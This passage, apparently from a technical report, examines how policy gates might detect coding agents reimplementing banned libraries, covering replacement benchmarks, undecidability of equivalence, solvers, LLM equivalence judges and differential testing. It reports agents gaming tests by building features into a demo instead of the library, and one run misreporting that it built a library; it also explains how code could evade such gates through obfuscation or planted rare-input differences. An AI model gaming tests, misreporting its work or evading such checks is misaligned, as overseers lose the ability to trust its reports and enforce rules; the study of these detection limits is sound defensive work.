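| express | Runs web servers | 1,170 | 6 | 18 |
| lodash | General-purpose utilities | 12,804 | 104 | 16 |

The second figure, 166 of 180 (92%), is more useful for a single project because the 99.8% gives most weight to projects with many checks. Change-case alone accounts for almost a third of all checks. Failures were also concentrated in a few projects, with all 37 for change-case coming from one project and the 104 for lodash from four.

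A library's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to replace. Singla and Davis classify zod as large, yet its replacements broke nothing in any of the 20 projects. The difficulty probably depends more on how much of a library a project uses, and how deeply.

Their interest in the idea began when they needed to convert mathematical formulas from MathML, a web standard, into the format that Microsoft Office uses. Adopting an existing converter would have meant more vetting, licensing concerns and a Java runtime in their cloud images. Instead, Claude spent an hour writing a converter of about 1,400 lines, which worked on their test documents on the first attempt.

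### What passing tests leave open

A project's own checks are weaker evidence than the hidden tests in the two benchmarks. Singla and Davis's agents could see all the checks and keep editing until they passed. Some checks, such as linters, hardly concern the library and can pass code that computes the wrong answer. Tests cover the cases the developers thought of. Suppose a project compares version numbers with semver but tests only plain releases such as 1.2.0 and 1.10.0. A replacement that compares the three numbers in order would pass. But semver also ranks 2.0.0-beta below 2.0.0, and a replacement that ignores the suffix would treat them as equal. The project would discover the difference only when someone published a beta version. Singla and Davis therefore claim only that the replacements preserve the behaviour that a project's checks test.

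An agent can also pass tests without building what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table written in the web framework React as a reusable library in another framework, Angular. The 222 behavioural tests ran against a demo application, because a table has to be on a page before anyone can click on it. In six runs without access to the tests, the agent produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them.

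In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not how they worked. It used the tests in 11 runs and passed 221 or 222 each time. But in 7 of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of four main features, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demo, and the library's version was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in a GPT-5.5 run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 in an Opus run whose demo did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent reported that it had built one.

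The experiment covered only one table and two models, so it can't establish how common this is, but it shows that code with the wrong structure can score almost perfectly. A ban on a library is partly a rule about structure. Test results alone are not enough to tell whether a project still depends on a library or whether a replacement would work elsewhere.

### Rewriting when nothing is banned

Agents sometimes rewrite code that they are free to use, so a policy gate that treats reimplementation as a sign of evasion could flag agents that weren't trying to get round a ban. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which banned nothing and encouraged agents to reuse their own earlier functions.

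RepoReuse has 75 chains of tasks in five established Python libraries. Each chain has five turns, and in each turn the agent has to write new functions that build on existing ones. A reference solution calls some functions from the original library and some from earlier turns. The agent starts every turn with no memory of the conversation, but its earlier code stays in the workspace. The instructions list the names and behaviour of the functions it wrote before, but don't name the library's functions, which the agent has to find itself.

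The main measure is the reuse rate, the share of functions called by the reference solution that the agent's code also calls directly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode did best of the eight combinations of model and harness, with a reuse rate of 75.7% for the library's functions and 86.4% for its own. Qwen3.7-plus had rates of only about half for the library's functions and two thirds for its own.

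A low reuse rate doesn't prove that an agent rewrote existing functions, since the agent may have found another way to do the task. The team therefore counted reimplementations separately. A function counts as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of its helpers, which are the functions it calls other than those built into Python. For example, if a function has five helpers, new code that calls four of them but not the function itself counts as a reimplementation. The measure leaves out functions with fewer than three helpers. It is a rough proxy, because two functions can use the same helpers for different purposes, and it misses rewrites that don't use the original's helpers.

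By this measure, 13.8% of the chains contained a reimplementation after the first turn and 50.8% after the fifth, averaged over the eight combinations. Even the best combination reached 25.3%. The agents' test pass rate hardly changed from turn to turn, so judging the work by its tests would not have revealed the duplication.

Agents often failed to find the library's functions. They read the source of 83.6% of the relevant ones in the first turn, but only 35.4% by the fifth. Failing to find functions can't explain why agents rewrote their own, because every combination read at least 98.9% of those. Qwen3.7-plus reused 67.8% of its own functions when it had the short list, but only 29.2% when it had the full source of its earlier work, about the same as with no information (30.0%). The list came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for part of the improvement.

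RepoReuse covers functions inside a project, and agents might behave differently with packages from a registry. The YUL trials suggest a similar habit with packages, since agents under no ban failed to declare the expected library in about a fifth of runs. In either setting, an agent's own version of existing code is weak evidence that it meant to evade a rule. A ban may even require the agent to write its own version. An agent that must fetch a web page without axios, for example, has to use another library or write the request code itself, and either can comply with the ban.

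## When functional equivalence can and cannot be decided

A policy gate that finds no text, import or file from a banned library could instead compare behaviour, by checking whether the submitted code and the library are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same result on every input. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) gives a definition that also covers programs that never finish on some inputs. Two programs are equivalent if, for each input, either both halt with the same output or neither halts.

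No algorithm can perform this check correctly for every pair of programs. The proof is short and uses an older result about programs that run forever.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program A and input n, whether A eventually halts on n. Suppose a program `halts(A, n)` could decide this. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes or stops if it is no. D would halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt on it, which is impossible, so `halts` cannot exist.

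In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to questions about what a program computes. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's function, not its text or speed. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that decides for every program whether it computes the same function as a given library function L. It doesn't cover properties of the text, such as containing the word `requests`, which a simple search can decide.

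This case is easy to prove directly. Assume that L returns an answer for at least one input, take any program A and input n, and build this:

```python
def Q(x):
    A(n)           # run A on n and ignore the result
    return L(x)
```

If A halts on n, Q goes on to do exactly what L does. If A never halts on n, Q never gets past its first line, so it returns nothing for any x and differs from L. Q is therefore equivalent to L exactly if A halts on n, and a checker that could always recognise programs equivalent to L would solve the halting problem. The general theorem has the same proof, with any program that has the property in place of L. (If programs that never return anything have the property, the proof uses a program without it.)

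Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider apply this reasoning to security checks in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. They call a check static if it always accepts or rejects a program in finite time before letting it run, and they show that static checks can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A static check can include a trial run, as long as the trial is certain to end. A policy gate that reads code, runs tests and always reaches a verdict is therefore static, so it can't reject everything equivalent to L and accept everything else.

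### Programs that always finish

The obvious reply is that real code has time limits, while the proof relies on a program that may hang. But the problem remains undecidable even if every program is certain to finish. Let L take a whole number and return a whole number, and build Q differently:

```python
def Q(x):
    if halts_within(A, n, steps=x):
        return L(x) + 1
    return L(x)
```

Here `halts_within` simulates A on n for x steps and reports whether A has stopped by then. The simulation always ends, so Q finishes on every input if L does. If A halts after 5,000 steps, Q agrees with L up to x = 4,999 and differs from then on. Q equals L on every input if and only if A never halts on n, and no algorithm can decide that in general. For a library function that takes text, x can be the length of the text. The problem remains undecidable even if the code must be fast, because simulating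 one step of A for each character adds only a modest amount of work.

For example, A could search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and k, with k above 2, such that a^k + b^k = c^k, and halt if it finds them. Q then equals L if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A code reviewer in 1990 could not have known whether these two short programs were equivalent. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that A never halts, so Q equals L.

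A fixed limit on running time makes functional equivalence decidable. If every call must end within a million steps, a program can read at most a million symbols of input. That leaves finitely many cases, so a checker could in principle try them all, though no computer could do so in practice.

Time limits can also mislead a checker. Miceli Barone and colleagues trained models on a game in which one model writes a variant of a program and another has to find an input on which the two programs differ. They stopped runs that exceeded a time limit, which they varied at random because, with a fixed limit, the first model could write a variant that waits until time runs out before returning the original's output.

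### Confirming a difference and confirming equality

Some undecidable questions are harder than others, and logicians rank them by the form of the statement to be decided. A Π1 statement has the form "for every x, R(x)", where a program can check R for any given x. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R for any given x and y.

If Q and L always halt, "Q equals L" is a Π1 statement, because it means that Q(x) = L(x) for every x, and running both programs settles each case. If L always halts but Q might not, it is a Π2 statement, because it means that for every x there is a number of steps t such that Q halts on x within t steps and returns L(x).

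The problem is also Π2-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any Π2 problem. To see this, take any program B and let Q(x) run B on x and then return L(x). Q equals L exactly when B halts on every input, and deciding whether a program halts on every input is a standard Π2-complete problem.

In the Π1 case, a checker can try x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It will eventually find a difference if one exists, but it will search forever if the programs are equal. One input is enough to prove a difference, and anyone can confirm it by running both programs. In the game by Miceli Barone and colleagues, the model gpt-4o-mini found such an input for 88% of the variants made from short programs held out of its training, and for 92% after training on the game. In the Π2 case, running both programs may never confirm a difference, because Q may differ from L only by running forever.

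This asymmetry makes a ban on exact equivalence hard to enforce. To reject code for computing the same function as L, the gate has to confirm that the two agree on every input, which it can't do by testing inputs when there are unlimited inputs. The gate could instead treat the code as equivalent until someone demonstrates a difference, but an agent could then easily pass by making its code differ from L on one obscure input.

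### Pairs that can be settled

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, but a particular pair can still be proved equivalent or different. For example, the two CRC-32 routines that JPlag scored at 0% similarity are provably equivalent on byte sequences of any length.

Both routines carry a 32-bit number from one byte to the next, start it at the same value, and flip all its bits at the end. They therefore agree on every input if they always compute the same new number from the same current number and next byte. There are 2^32 × 2^8 = 2^40 combinations of number and byte, which a computer testing a billion a second could check in about 18 minutes. Algebra is quicker. Four rounds of the bit-by-bit loop shift the number four places to the right and mix in a value that depends only on the four bits that drop off. The table in the second routine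 lists that value for each of the 16 possibilities.

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on each pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that both routines hold the same number after processing each byte. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every pair of programs, but people and software tools find them for many pairs.

If two functions always finish and have finitely many possible inputs, a checker can decide equivalence by trying every input. The time this takes rises steeply with the size of the input. At a billion tests a second, checking two functions that each take one 32-bit number would take about four seconds. With one 64-bit number it would take about 585 years, and with two 64-bit numbers around 10^22 years.

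Cleverer methods are often much faster than trying every input, but probably not always. Any computation on a fixed number of bits can be written as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT operations. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is coNP-complete. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always false, because a formula is always false exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of circuits in polynomial time. As with unlimited inputs, one input on which the circuits disagree proves that they differ, but there may be no short proof that they are equivalent.

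### Equivalence on the used part

Equivalence on the used part means agreement with the library only on the calls a given project makes and the inputs it passes. *Client-Specific Equivalence Checking* (Mora, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar idea for library updates. In one of its examples, the new version of a library returns different values from the old one for inputs below 10, but the program that uses it behaves as before because of how it calls the library. Mora and colleagues call the two versions equivalent with respect to that program.

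Singla and Davis set their agents a goal of this kind when replacing JavaScript libraries, and they define it formally. Let P be the package, R the project and M the local replacement. O_R stands for the ways in which R exercises P, including its calls, inputs, configurations and checks, and π keeps only the behaviour that is visible through them. The replacement has to satisfy

π_{O_R}(M) ≡ π_{O_R}(P)

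and M need not be equivalent to P as a whole. A semver replacement that ignores beta suffixes meets this condition until the project has to compare a beta version.

A checker also needs to know what counts as the same result. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, specify four things before comparing two programs:

- which inputs are admissible;
- which observable effects count, such as return values, error types, file writes and network traffic;
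- what to assume about outside services, files and clocks;
- how to treat programs that run out of time.

Suppose an agent replaces axios, a library for sending web requests, with code that fetches the same page but sends a different header. The two are equivalent if only the returned page counts, but not if network traffic also counts. The researchers require the specification to be fixed independently of the comparison, so that nobody can change it after seeing a disagreement.

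Comparing only the part of the code that the project uses doesn't make equivalence decidable in general. The check depends on which inputs the project can pass, and a project might pass a certain input only after some arbitrary program halts. The restriction can still help in practice, especially if the project passes only a few simple kinds of value.

Comparing only the part of a library that a project uses also makes a match less informative. Suppose a project uses lodash only to remove duplicates from a list. Code that does the same job is equivalent to lodash for that task, but it is also equivalent to many other libraries and to what a programmer who had never seen lodash would write. Even equivalence on every input doesn't prove copying. For example, all correct CRC-32 routines produce the same output because the standard specifies it.

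### Finding the function inside a larger program

The discussion so far assumes that L and Q are separate functions with matching inputs and outputs. But a gate usually receives a whole repository, where the code that does what L does may be spread over several functions, mixed with other code, or written to take its arguments in a different order. The gate has to choose a fragment and match its variables to L's inputs and output before comparing the two.

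A file of 1,000 lines contains 500,500 stretches of consecutive lines. If each stretch has five variables and L takes three arguments, there are 60 ways to match variables to arguments, which makes about 30 million comparisons for one library function in one file. Fragments made of separated lines would add many more. A few test inputs could eliminate most of the candidates, but many fragments won't run on their own.

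Kachroo and colleagues avoid much of this search by starting from matched entry points. If the two programs have different interfaces, a specification supplied with the task describes how to convert between them. A gate that checks for a hidden copy of a library's behaviour has no such specification.

### Obfuscation

Someone who wants to defeat a comparison can also obfuscate the code, which means rewriting it to work the same but be hard to understand. Cryptographers study a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which turns a circuit into another circuit with the same function. If someone obfuscates one of any two equivalent circuits of equal size this way, no efficient algorithm can tell which was the source noticeably better than by guessing.

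If one circuit comes from the banned library and the other from an independent implementation, with idle operations added to make the sizes equal, the obfuscated code gives a gate no usable evidence of which one it came from. Unlike Rice's theorem, which limits what a gate can determine about a program's function, this guarantee limits what a gate can determine about its origin, and it holds even for functions with finitely many inputs.

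A simpler procedure shows how this is possible, though it would generally take far too long to run. Given a circuit, it finds the smallest circuits that compute the same function and returns the first in alphabetical order. It would return the same result for any two equivalent circuits, so the result could not reveal which one it came from. Indistinguishability obfuscation achieves a similar effect against efficient checkers without the search.

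The guarantee doesn't hide the function, so a gate can still run the code and compare its outputs with L's. It also covers only the code, so the code's origin may still be traceable from logs of the agent's session. Cryptographers have known since 2020 how to build such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but the constructions still take far too much computing time and produce far too large a program for use on ordinary software.

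An organisation can also reject code that its reviewers can't read. This would exclude obfuscated circuits and cruder disguises, such as machine-scrambled names. It wouldn't show where the remaining code came from, though, because a readable rewrite can also have a low similarity score to the original.

### Checking with a solver

Software tools can decide whether many pairs of ordinary programs are equivalent. One such tool is an SMT solver, which tries to find values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or prove that there are none. To compare Q with L, a checker translates both into formulas and gives the solver the condition Q(x) ≠ L(x). If the solver finds such an x, the programs differ. If it proves that none exists, they agree on every input the translation covers. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

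Loops are the main difficulty, because such formulas have no loops. Many tools use bounded unrolling, writing out the loop body a fixed number of times and ignoring any run that needs more. For example, a solver can compare a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The two disagree for some negative n, but if n is restricted to 0 and above, eight copies of the loop body are enough for the solver to prove that they agree for n from 0 to 7.

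That result might not hold for larger n. Suppose an agent translates both versions into a language with unsigned 32-bit numbers. At n = 65,536 the product n(n + 1) no longer fits and wraps round, so the formula gives 32,768 while the loop correctly gives 2,147,516,416. A check with eight copies of the loop body would miss this. A higher bound covers more cases but takes longer, and only an invariant covers them all.

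Compiler engineers use such methods to check that an optimisation hasn't changed what a program does. For example, Alive2 checks optimisations in the widely used LLVM compiler with bounded unrolling (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026, *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*). Regression verification, a related method, compares successive versions of a program by matching corresponding parts. Both are easier because one program came from the other through known or limited changes. A ground-up rewrite offers fewer corresponding parts. Kachroo and colleagues add that solver methods need accurate models of outside libraries and side effects, which often aren't available for incomplete repositories or proprietary dependencies.

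### EquiBench

Language models can compare programs without running them or translating them into formulas. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs in each of six categories. The model receives both programs and a definition of equivalence, and answers yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

| Category | Language | Source of the equivalent pairs | Best accuracy in 2025 | Labels later contradicted by execution |
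|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCE | C | A compiler removes code that has no effect | 76.2% | Not tested |
| CUDA | CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler arranges the same calculation in two ways | 63.8% | Not tested |
| x86-64 | Assembly | An optimiser finds another version and formally verifies it | 84.5% | Not tested |
| OJ_A | Python | Two accepted answers to one programming-contest problem | 89.0% | 111 of 400 |
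| OJ_V | Python | A tool renames the variables | 96.5% | 0 of 400 |
| OJ_VA | Python | Two accepted answers, with renamed variables | 88.5% | 105 of 400 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, 82.3%. *EquiBench* also reports that when MOSS found little similarity between two programs, the models tended to answer "inequivalent" even if the programs were equivalent. This is a serious weakness for a gate meant to detect reimplementations, because a rewrite is likely to look different from the original.

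*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two of the Python categories. On the same pairs, o4-mini scored 82% on OJ_A and 91% on OJ_V, down from 89.0% and 96.5% in the original study. Some of the gap may be chance, since o4-mini's answers varied substantially between identical runs in the newer study.

An average score can also hide the fact that a model nearly always gives the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% on both categories. On a separate set of contest programs written by people, it recognised 98% of the equivalent pairs in the same language but only 4% to 7% of the inequivalent ones. On that set, o4-mini recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the inequivalent ones.

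Training on Haskell programs improved a model's performance on several EquiBench categories but helped little or not at all on C, CUDA and assembly, according to *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026).

Many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Kachroo and colleagues built a system on Claude Opus 4.6 in which one component proposes inputs on which two programs might differ. Two model calls then each predict the output of one program without seeing the other. The system answers "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". It disagreed with the labels on 230 of the 1,200 Python pairs, counting "unclear" as a disagreement. For 216 of those pairs, the researchers ran both programs on a proposed input and got different outputs.

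All 216 pairs were originally labeled "equivalent", because the researchers corrected a label only if they could demonstrate a difference. More than half of the pairs labeled equivalent in OJ_A and OJ_VA were therefore not equivalent. The original labels relied on the contests' tests, which both programs in each pair had passed. In one pair, the programs add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. For 10/3 and n = 16, the program that uses exact long division gives 48, while the one that uses floating-point arithmetic gives 50 because of a rounding error in the last digit.

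Because of these errors, scores on OJ_A and OJ_VA partly measure agreement with the contests' tests. A perfect judge would disagree with at least 111 labels in OJ_A and so score no more than 72%. To reach 89%, o4-mini must have agreed with at least 67 of the wrong labels. The scores are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, since o4-mini dates from April 2025.

Of 331 bug fixes that an AI agent wrote and that passed all their tests, the same system flagged 109, and execution confirmed that 94 of those behaved differently from the reference fix. The researchers didn't check the unflagged fixes, some of which may also differ. A policy gate that used such a system would also need a rule for "unclear" results. Rejecting them would block legitimate code, and accepting them would let some reimplementations through.

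### Equivalence proofs written by language models

A gate can check a proof that two programs are equivalent, but not a bare yes or no. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues tested whether models could write equivalence proofs that software can verify. They used 200 pairs of programs, 100 in each of two small languages invented for the purpose. Both languages use unfamiliar symbols for arithmetic and logic, and one also reverses the conditions of its loops and branches, so that a loop continues while its condition is false. Each pair contains 25 to 86 statements in total, with a median of 42.

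Each proof consists of claims about matching fragments of the two programs. Under each claim, if the programs' variables are related in a certain way before the fragments run, then either both fragments run forever or both finish with the variables related in another stated way. The checker also tests whether the result of one claim supplies what the next one needs. A model may leave a claim as an assumption, which the solver cvc5 then checks.

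One example from the study compares two versions of a routine that draws a row of pixels in the Mandelbrot set. The first resets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the second does so at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the versions equivalent, but claimed in its prose explanation that x and y always have the same values in both versions when the outer loop begins a new round. In a sample run, the values at the start of the second round are (0, 0) in one version and (5, 0) in the other. The proof checker rejects this claim. In its formal proof, Opus instead gave a correct invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

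The models first wrote each proof without help. In a second procedure, they tried to prove their remaining assumptions and received the checker's error reports for up to two rounds of revision.

| Model | Correct verdict in prose | Proof accepted without feedback | Proof accepted with feedback | Code covered by assumptions in proofs accepted without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | Over 97% | 16.3% |
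| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | About 50% | 94.1% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% | |

The acceptance rates overstate how much some models proved. Of the 80 Qwen proofs accepted without feedback, 50 derived nothing about any statement and left the whole argument to cvc5. The study included only program pairs that its cvc5-based checker could already validate, so it doesn't show that models can prove equivalences that the solver can't. The solver also unrolls loops only up to a bound, so when a proof leaves a loop to the solver, the result holds only up to that bound.

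The test languages have whole numbers, assignments, branches and loops, but no text, files or network connections, all of which a library such as axios needs. Sol and Opus still achieved impressive results within these limits, and error reports clearly helped every model.

A model's judgment of a proof cannot safely replace the checker. When asked to judge individual claims from their proofs, the models agreed with cvc5 98.8% of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 had refuted.

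A proof attempt can fail even when two programs are equivalent, so failure is not evidence of a difference. Every pair in the study was equivalent, yet 436 of the 1,000 attempts failed without feedback, and 203 still failed with it. Many of the failures without feedback came from malformed output or misapplied proof rules. A gate that treated failure as proof of a difference would have wrongly cleared 44% of these equivalent pairs without feedback and 20% with it.

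Proofs are more useful when a rule requires equivalence than when it forbids it. If an organisation allows an agent to replace a vetted function only with an equivalent one, it can ask the agent for a proof and reject the change if the agent doesn't supply one. If the rule bans equivalent code, the agent has no reason to prove that its code is equivalent to the library's, so the gate would have to find the proof itself.

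## Differential testing of a suspected rewrite

Even without a proof, a gate can run the suspected rewrite and the banned library on the same inputs and compare the results. This method, called differential testing, comes from compiler engineering. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers. A machine can generate millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should print, so the engineers gave each program to several compilers and investigated when one result differed from the rest. McKeeman also recommended the method for checking that new software duplicates the behaviour of an old application, which is close to what a gate has to check.

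For a suspect function Q and a library function L, the procedure is:

```python
def agreement(Q, L, draw, adapt, same, N):
    agree = 0
    for _ in range(N):
        x = draw()
        if same(run(Q, adapt(x)), run(L, x)):
            agree += 1
    return agree / N
```

`draw` picks an input, `adapt` converts it to Q's input format, `run` executes a function in isolation with a time limit, and `same` checks whether two results match. Someone has to choose each of these, as well as Q.

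### Finding Q and matching its interface

A gate can't test every fragment of a repository against L, so it needs a shortlist. *M3* (Collie, Ginsbach and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that writes a small program with a library function's behaviour, turns it into a search pattern and looks for that pattern in compiled code. It can recognise, for example, a hand-written loop that does the job of C's string-copying function `strncpy`. In more than a million lines of C and C++, it found over 7,000 uses of 94 library functions. It would probably miss a rewrite based on a different algorithm, because the pattern describes one way of doing the job.

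Q may also return the same answer in a different form. C's `isalpha` function reports whether a character is a letter. For a letter, one widely used C library returns 1024 and another returns 1, so comparing the results directly would show a difference for every letter. A short piece of code called an adapter fixes this by converting arguments and results.

In *Finding Substitutable Binary Code By Synthesizing Adapters*, Sharma, Hietala and McCamant (2017) automated the search for adapters by alternating between guesses and counterexamples. In one of their examples, Q limits a number x to the range 0 to 255, while the library function `clamp` takes a number, a lower limit and an upper limit. The tool first passes (0, 0, 0) to `clamp`, which gives the wrong result for x = 1. Its next guess, (0, x, x), works for 1 but fails for 509. The guess (x, x, 255) works for both but fails for a large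 negative number, and (x, 0, 255) works for every input the tool can explore.

The tool finds counterexamples by symbolic execution, which runs the code on symbols instead of concrete values and uses a solver to find values that make the results differ. It also matched three heavily obfuscated versions of CRC-32 to a plain one in under three minutes, though only for one-byte messages.

Flexible adapters also produce trivial matches. The function `islower`, which tests for lower-case letters, can replace `isupper` if the adapter adds 32 to the character code. Across 13,130 pairs of functions from a C library, one family of adapters produced 382 matches, but Sharma, Hietala and McCamant list only about 30 interesting ones and call the rest trivial. A gate's owner would have to decide in advance which conversions to allow.

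### Choosing inputs

Random inputs are easy to generate, but the differences they expose depend on their range. The M3 tool draws whole numbers evenly from −64 to 64. In that range, the loop and the formula for adding up the numbers from 0 to n give different results for 63 of the 129 values, all those below −1, so a random test would expose the difference almost at once. The versions with unsigned 32-bit numbers first give different results at n = 65,536, which is outside M3's range.

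Random data works poorly for code that expects structured input. McKeeman ranks test programs for C compilers on seven levels, from random characters up to programs that obey the language standard and resemble real ones. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words and symbols. For a library such as axios, a useful input includes a valid address, a set of options and a server that answers. Collie and colleagues describe generating data with such internal rules as an open problem. Testers also easily forget that inputs include command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables.

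Coverage-guided generation repeatedly mutates the inputs that reach new lines or branches. A language model can also read the code and write tests for it. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) combines the two to compare Python projects before and after a code change. It finds the public functions that lead to the changed private ones, prompts a model to write tests, and feeds back which changed lines in either version have not yet run. It exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests, and some of the others may not have changed behaviour at all. Measuring coverage in both versions would also matter for a suspected rewrite, since Q may have a branch that the library lacks, but there would be no short list of changed lines to target.

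### Running and comparing

Isolation protects the gate's machine from the suspect code and prevents one run from affecting the next, but starting fresh for every call can hide differences that depend on earlier calls. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports agent-written patches that worked on new objects but failed when a test first loaded the results of a database query and then deleted them. To catch this, a tester has to compare sequences of calls as well as single calls.

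Some functions, such as the identifier generator nanoid, return a different result on every call. A tester can give both programs the same random seed, but this helps only if they draw and use their random numbers in the same way. Hu and colleagues rerun every test and discard those whose result changes. The PatchDiff tool in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) runs each test 20 times on both versions. Such filters remove noise, but with nanoid they would remove every test that compares the identifiers themselves. The tester could still compare the identifiers' length and alphabet, but many other generators share these.

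Errors are hard to compare because two programs can reject the same input in different words. The C standard, for example, requires compilers to report certain mistakes but doesn't prescribe the wording. Hu and colleagues treat two errors as equal if they have the same type. Comparing messages as well would find a difference wherever an agent had phrased an error in its own way. If Q and L are in different languages, even comparing types requires a table that matches one language's error types to the other's.

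Comparing floating-point outputs requires a tolerance because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. McKeeman's team printed only a few significant digits to avoid such differences. A wider tolerance allows more rounding error but also makes different functions more likely to match.

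A differential test also needs a rule for programs that crash or run out of time. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) treats both events as one special output, so two programs that time out on an input count as agreeing on it, even if they would have given different answers with more time.

### What N agreements establish

Suppose Q and L agree on all N inputs, drawn independently from some distribution. Let ε be the probability that they differ on an input from that distribution. The chance of seeing no difference is

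(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

If ε is greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance is below δ. A tester can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. After 10,000 agreements, Q and L differ on at most 3/10,000, or 0.03%, of the distribution. Ten times as many agreements would reduce the bound to 0.003%.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose Q before seeing the results. Someone who tries many candidates and keeps one that agrees has to allow for lucky matches. Chan and Cotterell, who study how to recover a program from examples of its behaviour, use the more general bound

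ε ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

where p is the weight given to the candidate before testing. If a gate gives equal weight to the 30 million or so ways of matching fragments of a 1,000-line file to L, 10,000 agreements support a bound of only 0.2%, almost seven times weaker.

The bound also requires independent inputs, so it doesn't apply to coverage-guided testing, which chooses each input based on earlier ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that statistical estimates designed for independent inputs substantially understate the remaining risk in this kind of testing. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

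A tester can also estimate how likely the next input is to reach new code. An older method divides the number of code elements that have run in exactly one test by the number of tests. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example with 190 tests and 1,533 such elements, which produces an impossible probability of 8.07. Their own method divides the number of tests that ran at least one such element by the total number of tests. Three tests did, so the estimate is 1.6%. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of the older method's. Even if the estimate is accurate, the programs being compared could still differ in code that has already run, such as a sum that overflows only for large numbers.

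### One input among 2^64

The sampling bound limits how much of the distribution can differ, but says nothing about any particular input. Suppose L takes a 64-bit number and Q is this function:

```python
def Q(x):
    if x == KEY:
        return L(x) + 1
    return L(x)
```

Q differs from L on one input out of 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. The chance that 10,000 random tests include that input is about 1 in 1.8 quadrillion. The 0.03% bound is still correct, but for evenly drawn 64-bit numbers it allows up to 5.5 quadrillion differing inputs.

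*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) argues that random tests are good enough in practice, because most real defects affect a sizeable share of the inputs. That is reasonable for accidents such as off-by-one errors, but someone who plants a difference deliberately can make it as rare as they like. A reviewer or a solver may find the triggering input from the code, but whoever planted the difference can store only a cryptographic hash of that input, which leaves the test visible but hides the input that passes it.

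### When 65 tests are enough

Knowing how a function is built can make a small number of tests conclusive. CRC-32, the checksum written in two ways earlier, is affine over bits for messages of a fixed length. This means that each bit of the message, when set to 1, flips a fixed set of bits in the checksum, whatever the other bits are. For a 64-bit message m with bits m₁ to m₆₄,

crc(m) = c ⊕ m₁v₁ ⊕ m₂v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ m₆₄v₆₄

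Here ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, c is the checksum of the all-zero message, and vᵢ marks the checksum bits that change when message bit i flips. Testing the all-zero message gives c, and testing the message in which only bit i is 1 gives c ⊕ vᵢ, which reveals vᵢ. These 65 tests determine the checksums of all 2^64 messages. If Q is also affine and agrees with CRC-32 on the 65 messages, it agrees on every 64-bit message.

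The 65 tests are conclusive only if Q is affine. A CRC-32 routine that returns a different value for one secret message isn't affine, but the tests can't detect this unless they include that message. Evidence that Q is affine therefore has to come from its code.

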